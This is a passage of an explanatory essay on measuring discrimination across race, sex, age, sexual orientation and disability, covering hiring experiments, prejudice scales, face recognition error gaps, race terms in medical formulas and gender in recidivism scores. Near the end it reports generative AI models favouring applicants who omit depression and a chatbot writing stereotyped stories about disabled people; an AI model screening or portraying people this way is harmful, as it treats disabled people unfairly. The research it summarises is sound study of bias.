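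Researchers usually signal sexual orientation by listing membership of a gay and lesbian organisation on the CV. In the 2021 analysis, applicants who listed such a membership had a callback ratio of 0.65, compared with 1.06 for those who stated a same-sex orientation directly. Lippens and colleagues suspect that some employers object to activism rather than to the orientation itself. But only two experiments used direct statements, and the interval for their ratio runs from 0.55 to 2.05. Those experiments also took place in different settings from the others, so Lippens and colleagues suggest trying both signals in the same setting.

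Age is harder to isolate in a hiring experiment because people accumulate work experience as they get older. Suppose a 30-year-old applicant has eight years of relevant experience. If a 50-year-old applicant also lists eight years, the employer may wonder what she did for the other twenty. If she lists 28, the applicants differ in experience as well as age, and the employer may value the extra years or consider her overqualified. In both cases, the employer may be responding to something other than age.

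David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button (2019) sent more than 40,000 job applications to American employers from applicants aged about 30, 50 and 65. They gave some older applicants the same short work experience as younger ones and others a history that suited their age. They found robust evidence of discrimination against older women, especially those near retirement, but much less against older men once they had corrected for possible biases in the design.

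One of those biases comes from what a CV leaves out. Suppose younger and older applicants with identical CVs have the same average ability, but ability varies one and a half times as much among the older ones. If an employer needs someone at least one standard deviation above average (using the younger applicants' standard deviation), 16% of younger applicants and 25% of older ones are good enough. An unprejudiced employer would then have a reason to prefer older applicants, which could hide discrimination elsewhere. If the employer will take anyone down to one standard deviation below average, the figures are 84% and 75%, and the same employer would appear biased against older people. The economist James Heckman raised this problem for hiring experiments in general. It could distort results for any group, but there is a particularly clear reason to expect it with age, because older applicants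 have had longer to gain or lose skills.

The age range counted as "older" also varies by region. In the experiments that Lippens and colleagues analysed, older applicants were 37 to 56 in Europe and 50 to 66 in the United States. The older Europeans still did worse, receiving 48% fewer callbacks than younger applicants, compared with 31% fewer in the United States. Because age discrimination generally increases with the age gap, matching the ages might well widen the difference between the regions.

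Researchers usually have to signal a disability in words. One British letter stated "I am a person with cerebral palsy and am registered disabled". Other experiments mentioned volunteer work, a previous employer known for hiring disabled people, or a hospital stay that explained a gap in employment. Each of these gives the employer information beyond the disability itself. Some applications mentioned that the employer could claim a wage subsidy. In two studies this slightly reduced callbacks, possibly because employers took the subsidy as a sign that the disability was severe.

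A disability can also affect how well someone does a particular job, in which case a lower callback rate isn't necessarily discrimination. In a French study, applicants with impaired hearing faced twice as much discrimination when applying to be care assistants as when applying to be administrative managers. The study attributed this to contact with the public, but Schwitter and colleagues point out that hearing may matter for care work. Researchers try to avoid the problem by choosing jobs where the impairment shouldn't affect performance. Half of the 28 field tests that collected new data featured applicants who use wheelchairs, perhaps because it is easy to present them as equally productive in office work.

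This choice makes wheelchair users unusually well studied, and results for them don't represent disabled people in general. *Disability, Gender and Hiring Discrimination* (2023) reports that non-disabled applicants in Sweden got 33% more callbacks than wheelchair users, so wheelchair users got 25% fewer. In Hong Kong, applicants with past depression got callbacks 13% of the time, 64% less often than other applicants, who got them 36% of the time. In Greece, the callback rate was 44 percentage points lower for men with HIV. The studies differ in country, job and date as well as condition, and Schwitter and colleagues decided not to calculate an average because it would reduce this variety to a comparison of disabled and non-disabled people.

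Some experiments also mention that the applicant will need an adjustment at work. They test whether an employer is willing to make a reasonable accommodation, which studies that vary applicants' names rarely do. An employer might be willing to hire a wheelchair user who needs nothing changed but still reject one who asks for a different desk.

Better information about an applicant doesn't always help. In a British experiment, Antinyan and colleagues gave some applicants a good reference and stronger technical skills. They expected this to reassure employers who doubted that a wheelchair user would be productive, but the gap between wheelchair users and other applicants widened. A remedy that assumes employers only lack information would have failed here, even if it worked for another group.

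Despite these difficulties, the correspondence study is useful for more than race, and it has found large gaps on several axes. Glazko and colleagues used it on generative AI models that screen applications. In 90% of cases, the models favored applicants who didn't mention depression. But a researcher who applies the method to a new axis needs evidence that the signal conveys the group and little else, and the best way to get that evidence is to try more than one signal.

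### Rewriting an attitude scale

Researchers can also study prejudice by asking people about it, but people may be more willing to reveal some prejudices than others. All 14 field tests of wheelchair users found that they got fewer callbacks. In other studies, participants knew they were being studied and rated imaginary applicants. For wheelchair users and people with other visible impairments, ten of these studies found no significant difference in ratings, four found higher ratings and five found lower ones. Participants mostly gave lower ratings to applicants with mental health conditions. A questionnaire could therefore measure prejudice about mental illness reasonably well but miss much of the prejudice against wheelchair users.

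The items on a prejudice scale can also fail when applied to another demographic axis. In the 1920s the sociologist Emory Bogardus created a social distance scale to measure how closely people would accept members of a given race or nationality. The options run from close kinship by marriage to exclusion from the country, with friendship, living on the same street and working in the same occupation in between. Someone who would accept a group as neighbours but not as relatives by marriage shows more prejudice than someone who would accept both.

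This ordering doesn't work for sexism. A man who believes that wives should obey their husbands may be very keen to marry a woman, so he would score as unprejudiced on the marriage question. He may live with his wife and daughters and still object to a female colleague, which reverses the order Bogardus assumed. The question about working in the same occupation could still be useful, but not the scale as a whole. Social distance suits mental illness better, since many people do avoid having a neighbour or relative with a psychiatric diagnosis, and researchers have adapted the scale for that purpose.

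The modern racism scale was easier to adapt. The psychologist John McConahay designed it for white Americans who would reject openly racist statements but might still agree that discrimination was over or that Black people were demanding too much. In 1995 Janet Swim and colleagues used the same theory to write a modern sexism scale. They kept the theory's three main ideas: denying that discrimination continues, resenting demands for equality, and opposing special efforts to help.

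Some items only needed the group changed, so the statement that discrimination against Black people is no longer a problem in the United States became the same statement about women. Others were harder to adapt. An item about understanding the anger of Black people became one about understanding the anger of women's groups, and one about influence over school desegregation had no equivalent. The new scale also included items on whether television treats women in a sexist way and whether society treats husbands and wives equally, the second of which would be pointless on a scale about race.

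Swim and colleagues then tested whether people's answers separated modern sexism from the old-fashioned kind, such as the belief that women are less competent, as had happened with racism. The result supports using the theory for both axes. It doesn't establish measurement invariance between the scales, so someone with the same score on both isn't necessarily as sexist as they are racist.

### Contact with one group and attitudes to others

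Researchers have also taken ideas for reducing prejudice against one group and tested them on others. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport set out the contact hypothesis, which holds that people become less hostile to a group when they meet its members under good conditions, such as shared goals and institutional support. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp reviewed more than 500 studies and found an average correlation of about −0.21 between contact and prejudice. Averages for different groups ranged from about −0.27 for contact with gay and lesbian people to −0.18 for contact with elderly people. Most of these studies didn't assign contact at random, so the correlation could exist partly because less prejudiced people seek out more contact.

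*What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, a 2019 review by Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green, covers the 27 studies that randomly assigned contact between groups and measured its effects after a delay. On average, contact reduced prejudice by about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to make the typical participant less prejudiced than about 65% of the comparison group. But programmes aimed at racial or ethnic prejudice had substantially weaker effects than the others. None of those programmes involved people over 25, so an employer has little basis for assuming that the average effect applies to race training for its managers.

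The true effects may be smaller than reported on every axis. In *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, Lowe (2025) describes signs that researchers in this field have chosen analyses that produced significant results and left other results unpublished, and therefore combines preregistered experiments. Selective publication could also distort comparisons between groups if researchers studying one axis were more likely to leave disappointing results unpublished.

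Contact with one group may improve attitudes to another. Psychologists call this the secondary transfer effect, and it is the human counterpart of a beneficial spillover. In a 2009 analysis of German surveys, Pettigrew found that people who had more contact with foreigners also had more favourable attitudes to gay and homeless people. The pattern was consistent with people first becoming more positive about foreigners and then extending that attitude to others. He thought the effect was probably limited to groups that people see as similar, for example in status or stigma.

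Surveys like these can't rule out that generally tolerant people meet more foreigners and also like other groups more. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to have contact with one group and measuring their attitudes to several others, including groups with little apparent connection to it. Even strong transfer wouldn't help with every axis. Men and women, for example, already have plenty of contact, as Reid pointed out when comparing racism with sexism.

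The same caution applies to the language models that researchers have trained with techniques from this literature. A technique that reduces racial prejudice in people might not reduce their ageism, and a model might not respond to the technique as people do.

### Attitudes that changed at different speeds

Prejudices have also changed at very different rates. Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji (2019) studied trends in 4.4 million tests that Americans took online from 2007 to 2016. The tests of implicit attitudes measure how quickly people sort words and pictures. Someone who is faster when "old" shares a key with "bad" than when it shares one with "good" gets a score that indicates a preference for the young.

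| Implicit bias about | Change from 2007 to 2016 |
|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | Fell by about 33% |
| Race | Fell by about 17% |
| Skin tone | Fell by about 15% |
| Age | Changed by less than 5% |
| Disability | Changed by less than 5% |
| Body weight | Increased |

All six self-reported attitudes moved towards neutrality, but the implicit tests didn't show prejudice declining for age, disability or weight. The participants were volunteers on a website, so they don't represent the whole population, and reaction times are an indirect guide to how people behave. But all six trends came from the same kind of test, so it is hard to attribute the contrast between sexual orientation and disability to the method.

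Hiring experiments show less change. IZA World of Labor describes discrimination as relatively stable over recent decades, and the apparent exceptions are doubtful. Lippens and colleagues' 2021 analysis found that the ethnic gap in Europe shrank by 23 percentage points between 2006 and 2020, but IZA World of Labor attributes the decline entirely to a change in which groups researchers studied. For example, if applicants of Middle Eastern and North African descent get 41% fewer callbacks and another minority gets 19% fewer, reducing the first group's share of the experiments from 60% to 40% lowers the average penalty from 32% to 28%, even if employers behave the same.

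For gender, the reviews disagree on the direction of change. The 2021 analysis found that employers favoured women until 2010 and treated the sexes equally afterwards, though this difference disappeared when outliers were removed. IZA World of Labor cites a different synthesis in which women were at a disadvantage before 2009 and had a slight advantage afterwards. Neither trend can safely be used to estimate how discrimination has changed on another axis. Reducing an old measurement of implicit age bias by 17%, to match the decline for race, would probably understate the problem.

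## Face recognition, medical formulas and criminal risk scores

Hiring experiments vary one signal at a time, but everyday systems handle people who differ in race, sex and age at once. The designers of these systems have sometimes used group labels for one of these traits but refused to use them for another.

### False matches and missed matches

A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares the lists to score how similar two photographs are. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. The system makes a false match when photographs of two different people reach the threshold, and it misses a match when two photographs of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

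The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face recognition. It uses the same procedure for every demographic axis, counting each group's errors at a fixed threshold. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, explains that systems in use also have a single threshold, because they usually can't adjust it to the person in the photograph.

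NIST describes the leading algorithms as very accurate, but most still produce more false matches for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and the very young. One algorithm wrongly matches about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. If this algorithm compared a person's face with those of 100 other people of the same sex, age group and country, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 0.6% for the men and 75% for the women. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that gaps remained in the September 2026 results.

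NIST found a similar pattern in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs. False positives and false negatives followed different patterns on each demographic axis.

| Axis | False matches in 2019 | Missed matches in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Race or region of birth | Up to 100 times more common for some countries than others | Usually less than a threefold gap, with an order that depends on the photographs |
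| Sex | 2 to 5 times more common for women | Often more common for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Most common for the oldest adults and youngest children | Often more common for younger people, with many exceptions |

Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes a 2022 follow-up in which the gaps had narrowed, though it was hard to say by how much. Progress also varies by developer. In NIST's current tests of searches through a large database, one algorithm raises about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. For another, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women. The database holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gives the algorithms more chances to make a mistake, but this explains only a small part of the 200-fold gap.

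Even with a common procedure, the tests don't cover the axes equally. The database tests compare sexes and regions of birth but leave out age. For tests that compare two photographs, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* summarises the age gap as the false match rate for people over 65 divided by the rate for those aged 20 to 35. That ratio omits everyone under 20, even though the algorithm that did so badly on older Nigerian women also wrongly matched Kenyan women aged 20 and under about once in 200 comparisons.

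### One gap, several causes

Training data is a likely cause of the racial gap in false matches. Grother and colleagues found that several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. They didn't train any algorithms or analyse causes, so the developer's location is only indirect evidence about the training data. Balancing the data may not be enough to close the gap. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) cites research in which equal numbers of people and images from each group didn't produce equal accuracy.

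Missed matches depend much more on the photograph. A badly lit picture of a dark-skinned person may lack detail, and a camera at the wrong height will capture a very tall or short person at an angle. In the 2019 tests, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had more missed matches in hurried border photographs. In American police mugshots, which are taken to a common standard, Black people had the fewest missed matches. Grother and colleagues warned that the mugshot result might partly reflect differences between racial groups in how much time had passed between photographs, since ageing strongly affects missed matches.

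Changes in a person's face over time are the obvious cause of age-related missed matches, but they can't explain why an algorithm confuses two different women of 70 in good photographs. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) cites studies that link gender gaps in accuracy to hairstyles and to differences in regions of the face. Fixing the lighting might therefore reduce missed matches for dark-skinned people but leave the false match gap between men and women unchanged.

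*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) tested facial recognition on synthetic faces degraded with blur, low resolution and other defects. As the images got worse, gaps in false matches between groups defined by race and gender shrank, so an auditor who recorded only false matches would have seen an improvement. But gaps in missed matches grew, with Black and Asian women generally doing worst.

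Corrections don't necessarily help on every demographic axis. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) found that women's false match rate was 1.7 to 2.7 times men's in one collection of real faces. After a correction that rescales each score against a reference set of other faces, the range was 2.1 to 2.7.

NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches, which protects every group from false matches without anyone having to label people by group. This also causes more missed matches for everyone, and perhaps especially for groups that are often photographed badly. How much that matters depends on the use. A missed match at an airport gate usually means showing a paper document, while a false match on a stadium watchlist can get a bystander thrown out.

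These tests show a difference for a given algorithm, threshold and set of photographs. They use official photographs and mostly treat country of birth as a stand-in for race, so they can't give the error rates of a shop's security cameras. They also leave out people whose faces the camera can't capture. Brown (2026), in *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test*, points out that an accurate system remains inaccessible to someone who can't provide a usable sample.

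### A kidney patient under two equations

Medical formulas often include the patient's group membership. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring GFR directly involves infusing a chemical and tracking how quickly the body clears it, so doctors usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Someone with more muscle has more creatinine than someone with less, even if their kidneys work equally well. The group terms in the formula are meant to correct for such differences.

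*Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the equation that American kidney specialists adopted in 2021, known as CKD-EPI:

eGFR = 142 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 if female

S is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The 2009 version had the same structure with slightly different numbers and one more term:

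eGFR = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 if female × 1.159 if Black

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4, S/κ is 1.56, so the "min" term equals 1. The old equation gives 141 × 0.586 × 0.656 = 54.2, or 62.8 if he is Black. The new equation gives 142 × 0.588 × 0.689 = 57.5 whatever his race.

| Man of 60 | Old equation, not Black | Old equation, Black | New equation |
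|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine 1.3 | 59.3 | 68.7 | 62.9 |
| Creatinine 1.4 | 54.2 | 62.8 | 57.5 |

A result that stays below 60 for three months is a standard sign of chronic kidney disease. The change moves a Black man with a creatinine of 1.4 below 60 and a white man with a creatinine of 1.3 above it.

The sex and age terms that remain in the equation have larger effects than the removed race term, which changed the result by 15.9%. Under the new equation, a woman of 60 with a creatinine of 1.4 gets a result of 43.1, which is 25% lower than that of a man with the same age and creatinine. Most of the sex adjustment is in κ, so the multiplier of 1.012 makes it look smaller than it is. Ageing from 30 to 70 lowers the result by 22% if creatinine stays the same.

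### Reasons for dropping race and keeping sex

The creators of an earlier equation, published in 1999, justified its race term by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* calls this claim a misconception unsupported by evidence. Black participants in the original studies did have higher creatinine at the same measured GFR. The dispute is about what explains this difference and whether a doctor should apply it to an individual patient.

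Critics gave several reasons for removing the term. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* treats sex and age as biological variables but race as a social and political category whose definition varies from place to place. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* adds that clinics had no standard way of recording race and no clear rule for multiracial patients. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* stresses that, by making Black patients' kidneys look healthier, the term could delay diagnosis, referral to a specialist and a transplant.

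An American task force compared 26 approaches before recommending the new equation. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the task force's six criteria, which included agreement with measured GFR and the consequences for care. Researchers refitted the equation without race to the whole population, which is why the non-Black man's result also changed. Simply deleting the race term from the old equation would have given every patient the old non-Black result.

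Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects to removing race from the equation because the old version gave Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR the same treatment recommendations. He cites a projection that the 2021 equation would remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of another blood marker, supports part of his case, reporting that the 2021 equation tends to slightly overestimate GFR in non-Black people and underestimate it in Black people. In fairness terms, the older equation was better calibrated within each group.

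That objection is serious, but it doesn't question the division of patients into Black and non-Black. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* cites preliminary evidence that the 2009 equation substantially overestimated kidney function in Indian patients, all of whom it counted as non-Black. The equation's race term, fitted to Black and non-Black Americans, could not correct for this. European laboratory specialists still support the 2009 equation but don't report separate values for Black patients, so the same person can get different results in Paris and Chicago.

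Calling sex biological doesn't fully justify the sex term either, because the term stands in for muscle and will mislead for a woman with an unusual amount of it. The case for keeping it is that the average difference in muscle between men and women is large and appears in every population, while the proposed difference between races is smaller and much less well established. On age, *Kidney function estimation equations*, a 2025 review, objects that the 2009 equation assumes a single relationship between creatinine and GFR for everyone aged 18 and over.

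Dropping race also affected people differently by age. *The Implication of Dropping Race from the MDRD Equation to Estimate GFR* recalculated results for African American patients and found that many moved to a worse stage of disease. Under one of the two equations tested, those who moved were significantly older than those who didn't. Doctors already disagree about whether the normal decline in kidney function with age should be called a disease, so a change meant to make the formula fairer by race has also increased the number of older Black patients whose diagnosis is disputed because of their age.

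For Black patients, a lower kidney function estimate can mean getting onto a transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a drug or turn down a relative who wants to donate a kidney. There is little recent evidence on actual care. *A Single-Center Assessment*, a 2026 study of Black patients' access to transplants, concludes that a policy change is not enough. Data from a single hospital can't show what happened nationally, and an equation is only one of many obstacles to a transplant.

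Measuring something closer to kidney function may make much of the dispute unnecessary. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, a January 2026 review, reports that race-free equations combining creatinine with cystatin C, a blood protein, are more accurate and have smaller differences between Black and non-Black people.

### Lung and heart formulas

Lung specialists and cardiologists have also dropped race from their formulas while keeping sex. Older lung-function standards expected a lower capacity from a Black person than from a white person of the same age, sex and height, so an identical reading looked healthier in the Black patient. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended reference values that ignore race but still account for age, sex and height. The standard American calculator of heart risk used to have separate equations for Black and white people as well as for men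 and women. Its successor, PREVENT, which the American Heart Association introduced in 2023, has separate equations only for men and women.

The effect of removing race from a medical formula depends on whether the race term made Black patients look healthier or sicker. In the kidney and lung formulas it made them look healthier, so removing it tends to reveal more disease. The heart calculator usually gave them a higher risk than white people with the same blood pressure and cholesterol, which could qualify them for preventive drugs earlier. Removing race from that calculator may mean some Black patients are no longer warned of their risk. Evidence that race-free formulas help Black kidney patients therefore doesn't show that they help with heart disease, even though the demographic axis and the correction are the same.

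### Gender in recidivism scores

A recidivism score estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Suppose 800 men and 200 women have the same age and criminal record, and that 40% of the men and 25% of the women are later rearrested. A score that ignores gender gives them all the average, (320 + 50)/1,000 = 37%, which overstates the women's risk by 12 percentage points and understates the men's by 3. A judge who treats anything above 35% as high risk would classify all the women that way. Adding gender to the score corrects both errors.

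Eric Loomis challenged this practice in Wisconsin. A judge referred to his high score on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, when sentencing him to six years in prison. His lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), argued that relying on COMPAS violated his right to due process because the tool considers gender. Loomis also objected that he couldn't check the tool's method because its maker kept it secret. The State answered, in a brief posted on the Wisconsin Court System's site, that COMPAS was more accurate than any other way of assessing risk and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his gender.

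The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Loomis in July 2016, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that the court reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that accounts for gender is more accurate. The court also agreed with the State that Loomis had not proved that the sentencing court relied on his gender. In the example above, accounting for gender would have raised his score from 37% to 40%.

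A weak point in the court's reasoning on accuracy was that Wisconsin hadn't tested the software on its own population, which the justices acknowledged elsewhere in the opinion, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. A general difference between men and women suggests that using gender will help, but it doesn't show that this tool gets the size of the difference right. The ruling allowed judges to use the scores only within limits and alongside other considerations.

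### Why the same argument meets resistance for race

The same arithmetic applies to race. If Black defendants with a given record are rearrested more often than white defendants with the same record, a score that includes race will predict rearrest more accurately. COMPAS doesn't take race as an input, but the justices in Loomis's case still cited concerns about how its risk factors correlate with race.

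One objection to the argument is that an arrest isn't the same as a crime. Suppose 40% of both Black and white defendants reoffend, but police arrest 75% of the Black reoffenders and 50% of the white ones. The rearrest rates will be 30% and 20%. A score that included race would match those rates exactly, making a difference in policing look like a difference in dangerousness. Police may treat men and women differently too, so the objection could also apply to gender. But the gender gap in arrests is stronger evidence of a real difference in offending, because it is very large for crimes such as homicide, where arrests depend less on whom officers choose to stop.

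But leaving race out doesn't remove the distortion. If heavier policing gives a Black defendant three past arrests for behaviour that would give a white defendant two, a score that leaves out race counts the extra arrest against him. Including race could then lower his score, just as including gender lowers a woman's. People who oppose using race because it would mark Black defendants as dangerous have much less reason to oppose a correction that lowers their scores.

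The causes of group differences in crime therefore explain only part of why risk scores treat race and gender differently. They give a reason to distrust arrest data on race, but a forecast can use the gender gap in crime whether or not the gap is biological. History explains more of the difference. Adding points because someone is Black repeats an old association between Black people and crime, which a theory such as Hellman's would count as demeaning. Adding points because someone is male has no comparable meaning, although men make up most prisoners and the added points lengthen their sentences. American law distinguishes race from gender more sharply than either reason would suggest. Courts are far more suspicious of racial classifications, even those meant to help a disadvantaged group, than of gender classifications.

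In statistical terms, the kidney equation and the recidivism score use the same attribute-aware method. Each estimates an average difference between groups and applies it to individuals, which improves the fit to the data whether the groups are defined by sex or by race. Because the fit improves on both axes, accepting the group term for one and rejecting it for the other has to be justified by how closely the label tracks the real cause, how reliable the recorded outcome is, and who is harmed by mistakes.

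In face recognition, setting separate thresholds for how closely faces must match could equalise false match rates between groups, but Grother and colleagues discounted the idea of tailoring thresholds to individual users. At a passport gate, varying the threshold with age would at least be feasible, since the passport contains a date of birth. Varying it with race would require an official or a machine to guess each traveller's race first.

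## Studies with and about disabled people

In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, Trewin (2018), an accessibility researcher at IBM, argues that fairness for disabled people differs from fairness by race, gender or age, partly because information about disability can be missing. A passport, for example, records a traveller's date of birth and sex, but not whether they are autistic, have epilepsy or are recovering from a stroke. Trewin also argues that disabled people differ so much from one another that they hardly form a group in the statistical sense.

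### Diversity and disclosure

Trewin follows the United Nations convention on disability rights in treating disability as a mismatch between what a person needs and what her surroundings provide. Stairs disable a wheelchair user who has no trouble with a web form, while someone with dyslexia may manage the stairs but struggle with the form. Impairments also vary in severity, change over time and occur together. Machine learning works by finding patterns that many cases share, so it can treat an unusual person as noise. IBM had cut the error gap between Black women and white men in its face analysis system about tenfold by balancing the training data. Trewin doubts that balancing would work as well for disability, which has too many forms and degrees to balance.

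Later studies support the claim about diversity. In *I wouldn't say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023), 56 participants could choose as many descriptions of their disability as applied, and they chose 120 in total. Stereotypes also vary by disability. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that people often see those with psychotic conditions as hostile and incompetent, but those with neurocognitive conditions as warm and incompetent, so a test only for pity would miss the stereotype of hostility.

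People also have good reasons to keep a disability private. In a field experiment that Trewin cites, mentioning a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome in a cover letter reduced employers' positive replies by 26%, and other hiring experiments found similar effects. Students sued ACT, an American testing organisation, for revealing their disabilities to the colleges they were applying to.

But race and gender are less uniform than Trewin's contrast suggests. In the hiring experiments, some ethnic minorities faced more than twice the penalty others did, and an average for women can hide what happens to Black women. When it comes to disclosure, disability and sexual orientation also have more in common with each other than either has with race. People can conceal their sexual orientation, their religion or that they are transgender, often for the same reasons that others conceal depression.

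Disability differs more clearly from other axes in what people need. Two Black applicants facing a prejudiced recruiter would both benefit if the recruiter couldn't see their names. But a deaf applicant and a blind applicant facing the same video interview need different changes, since captions don't help the blind applicant. Needs also vary within other groups, as some women are pregnant and most aren't, but they vary far more among disabled people.

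### Equal pass rates that exclude everyone who signs

This variety means that group averages can look right while a process shuts some people out completely. Suppose 1,000 people, 50 of them deaf, take a timed video interview in which software scores their speech and how quickly they answer. Thirty of the deaf applicants speak for themselves. The other 20 sign through an interpreter, so their answers are delayed and the software scores the interpreter's voice. The firm notices that deaf applicants do badly and lowers their pass mark until their pass rate matches that of hearing applicants.

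| Applicants | Number | Passed | Qualified | Qualified and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not deaf | 950 | 380 (40%) | 475 | 285 (60%) |
| Deaf | 50 | 20 (40%) | 25 | 15 (60%) |
| Deaf, speaking | 30 | 20 (67%) | 15 | 15 (100%) |
| Deaf, signing | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Deaf and non-deaf applicants now pass at the same rate overall, and also among the qualified (60%) and the unqualified (20%). The statistical parity, equal opportunity and average odds differences are all zero, yet nobody who signs has passed. The lower pass mark helped deaf applicants who speak but couldn't help those who sign, because signers' scores have almost nothing to do with their ability. Reweighing the firm's past records would also fail if every successful deaf applicant in them spoke.

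Counting signers separately would expose the problem here. If each signer had a 40% chance of passing, all 20 would fail only about once in 27,000 times. But if only three had applied, there would be a 22% chance that all of them failed. And no firm can run a separate count for every combination of impairment, severity and equipment.

Trewin illustrates a similar point with a firm that shortlists 20 of 1,000 applicants. Fifty of the applicants are disabled, so parity requires just one disabled person on the list. The firm could meet that target even if an inaccessible online test had excluded all five applicants who use screen readers or magnifiers.

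Trewin also considers individual fairness, which requires similar outcomes for similar people. A tester can check this without knowing who is disabled, but someone has to define "similar". If the definition includes the time people take to finish a test, screen reader users will look less like other qualified applicants than they are.

### Changing the test instead of the score

A reasonable accommodation is a change to a job, test or process that lets a particular disabled person take part on fair terms. For applicants who sign, the firm could remove the time limit and have a person assess their answers, or it could replace the video with a written exercise. The standard mitigations have no direct counterpart, because they change the training data, the model or the decisions, but not how the firm measures people.

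Suppose a firm gives applicants a test with 60 questions and a 60-minute limit. Most applicants need a minute per question, but a blind applicant using a screen reader needs 90 seconds and reaches only 40 questions. If she knows three quarters of the answers, she scores 30, while a sighted applicant with the same knowledge scores 45. A 15-point bonus would close that gap, but it would be too small if she knew every answer (40 against 60) and too large if she knew half (20 against 30). Multiplying her score by 1.5 would be right on average, but the firm would have to know how fast she works, which it can't infer from her blindness. Giving her 90 minutes would let her reach all 60 questions, so the firm could find out what she knows.

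Accommodation usually requires disclosure, because someone who asks for extra time reveals a disability to the people deciding whether to hire her. If the job doesn't require speed, the firm can avoid this by dropping the time limit for everyone. For emergency call handlers, speed is part of the work, so extra time might not be reasonable. People sometimes need accommodation on other axes too, as in Moreau's example of a Muslim employee who needs time to pray. The law requires some accommodations, but designers can also plan for them before anyone has to ask.

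Statistical corrections can still be useful alongside accommodation. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation of a hiring assessment whose models aimed to limit unequal outcomes. The evaluation used data on 400,000 people to compare candidates who had accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with those who didn't, and found that the mitigations worked. This is good evidence that standard methods can be useful for disability. But the candidates with accommodations had disclosed a need and received an adjustment, so the result may not hold for disabled people who had done neither.

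### What disabled people noticed

Much of the evidence about harms beyond unequal decisions comes from asking disabled people. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) reports on a workshop of 40 people, including disabled people, advocates, and specialists in AI and accessibility. One participant had a friend who moves a wheelchair backwards by pushing with their feet, which a self-driving car might fail to recognise. Another had seen a dishevelled man pacing and muttering in an airport lounge. Security software might flag him as a threat, though he could be autistic or afraid of flying. The workshop also identified software that scores facial movements in video interviews as a risk for autistic people, blind people who don't make eye contact, and people who have had a stroke. Designers can use such scenarios to decide what to test,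 but not to estimate how often the errors happen.

Gadiraju and colleagues had their 56 participants try a chatbot in 19 small focus groups. The opening prompts were neutral, such as a request for a story about a disabled person doing their job. In one story, a man in a wheelchair couldn't cross the street because there was no ramp, until a little girl carried him across. In another, a man with no legs was tired of people laughing at him, so he became a successful comedian and bought himself new legs. When a prompt didn't specify a disability, the chatbot mentioned wheelchairs more often than anything else.

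Participants recognised these stories as "inspiration porn", a term for treating disabled people as uplifting examples to others. They objected that the characters were helpless and that strangers handled them without asking. But they rarely called the answers toxic or offensive, and suggested 33 other terms for rating them, including "dehumanizing" and "violation of autonomy". The study's chatbot is now old, and asking for a story about a disabled person makes a model more likely to make disability the point. The study is therefore better evidence of which harms to look for than of how common they are today.

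Two later studies tested whether models can recognise ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), models rated the harm in 200 comments lower than 130 disabled participants did, and the participants found the models' explanations condescending. The results were more encouraging in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), where disabled participants agreed with GPT-4o's annotations of ableist language as much as with those of trained members of the disability community. Spotting a biased phrase in someone else's text may be easier for a model than giving a disabled user a good answer.

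Many disabled people value language models despite their faults. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes disabled people as early and intensive users of these models, and cites research in which autistic workers relied on one for help with communication, calling it "the only thing I can trust".

### A test built with disabled people

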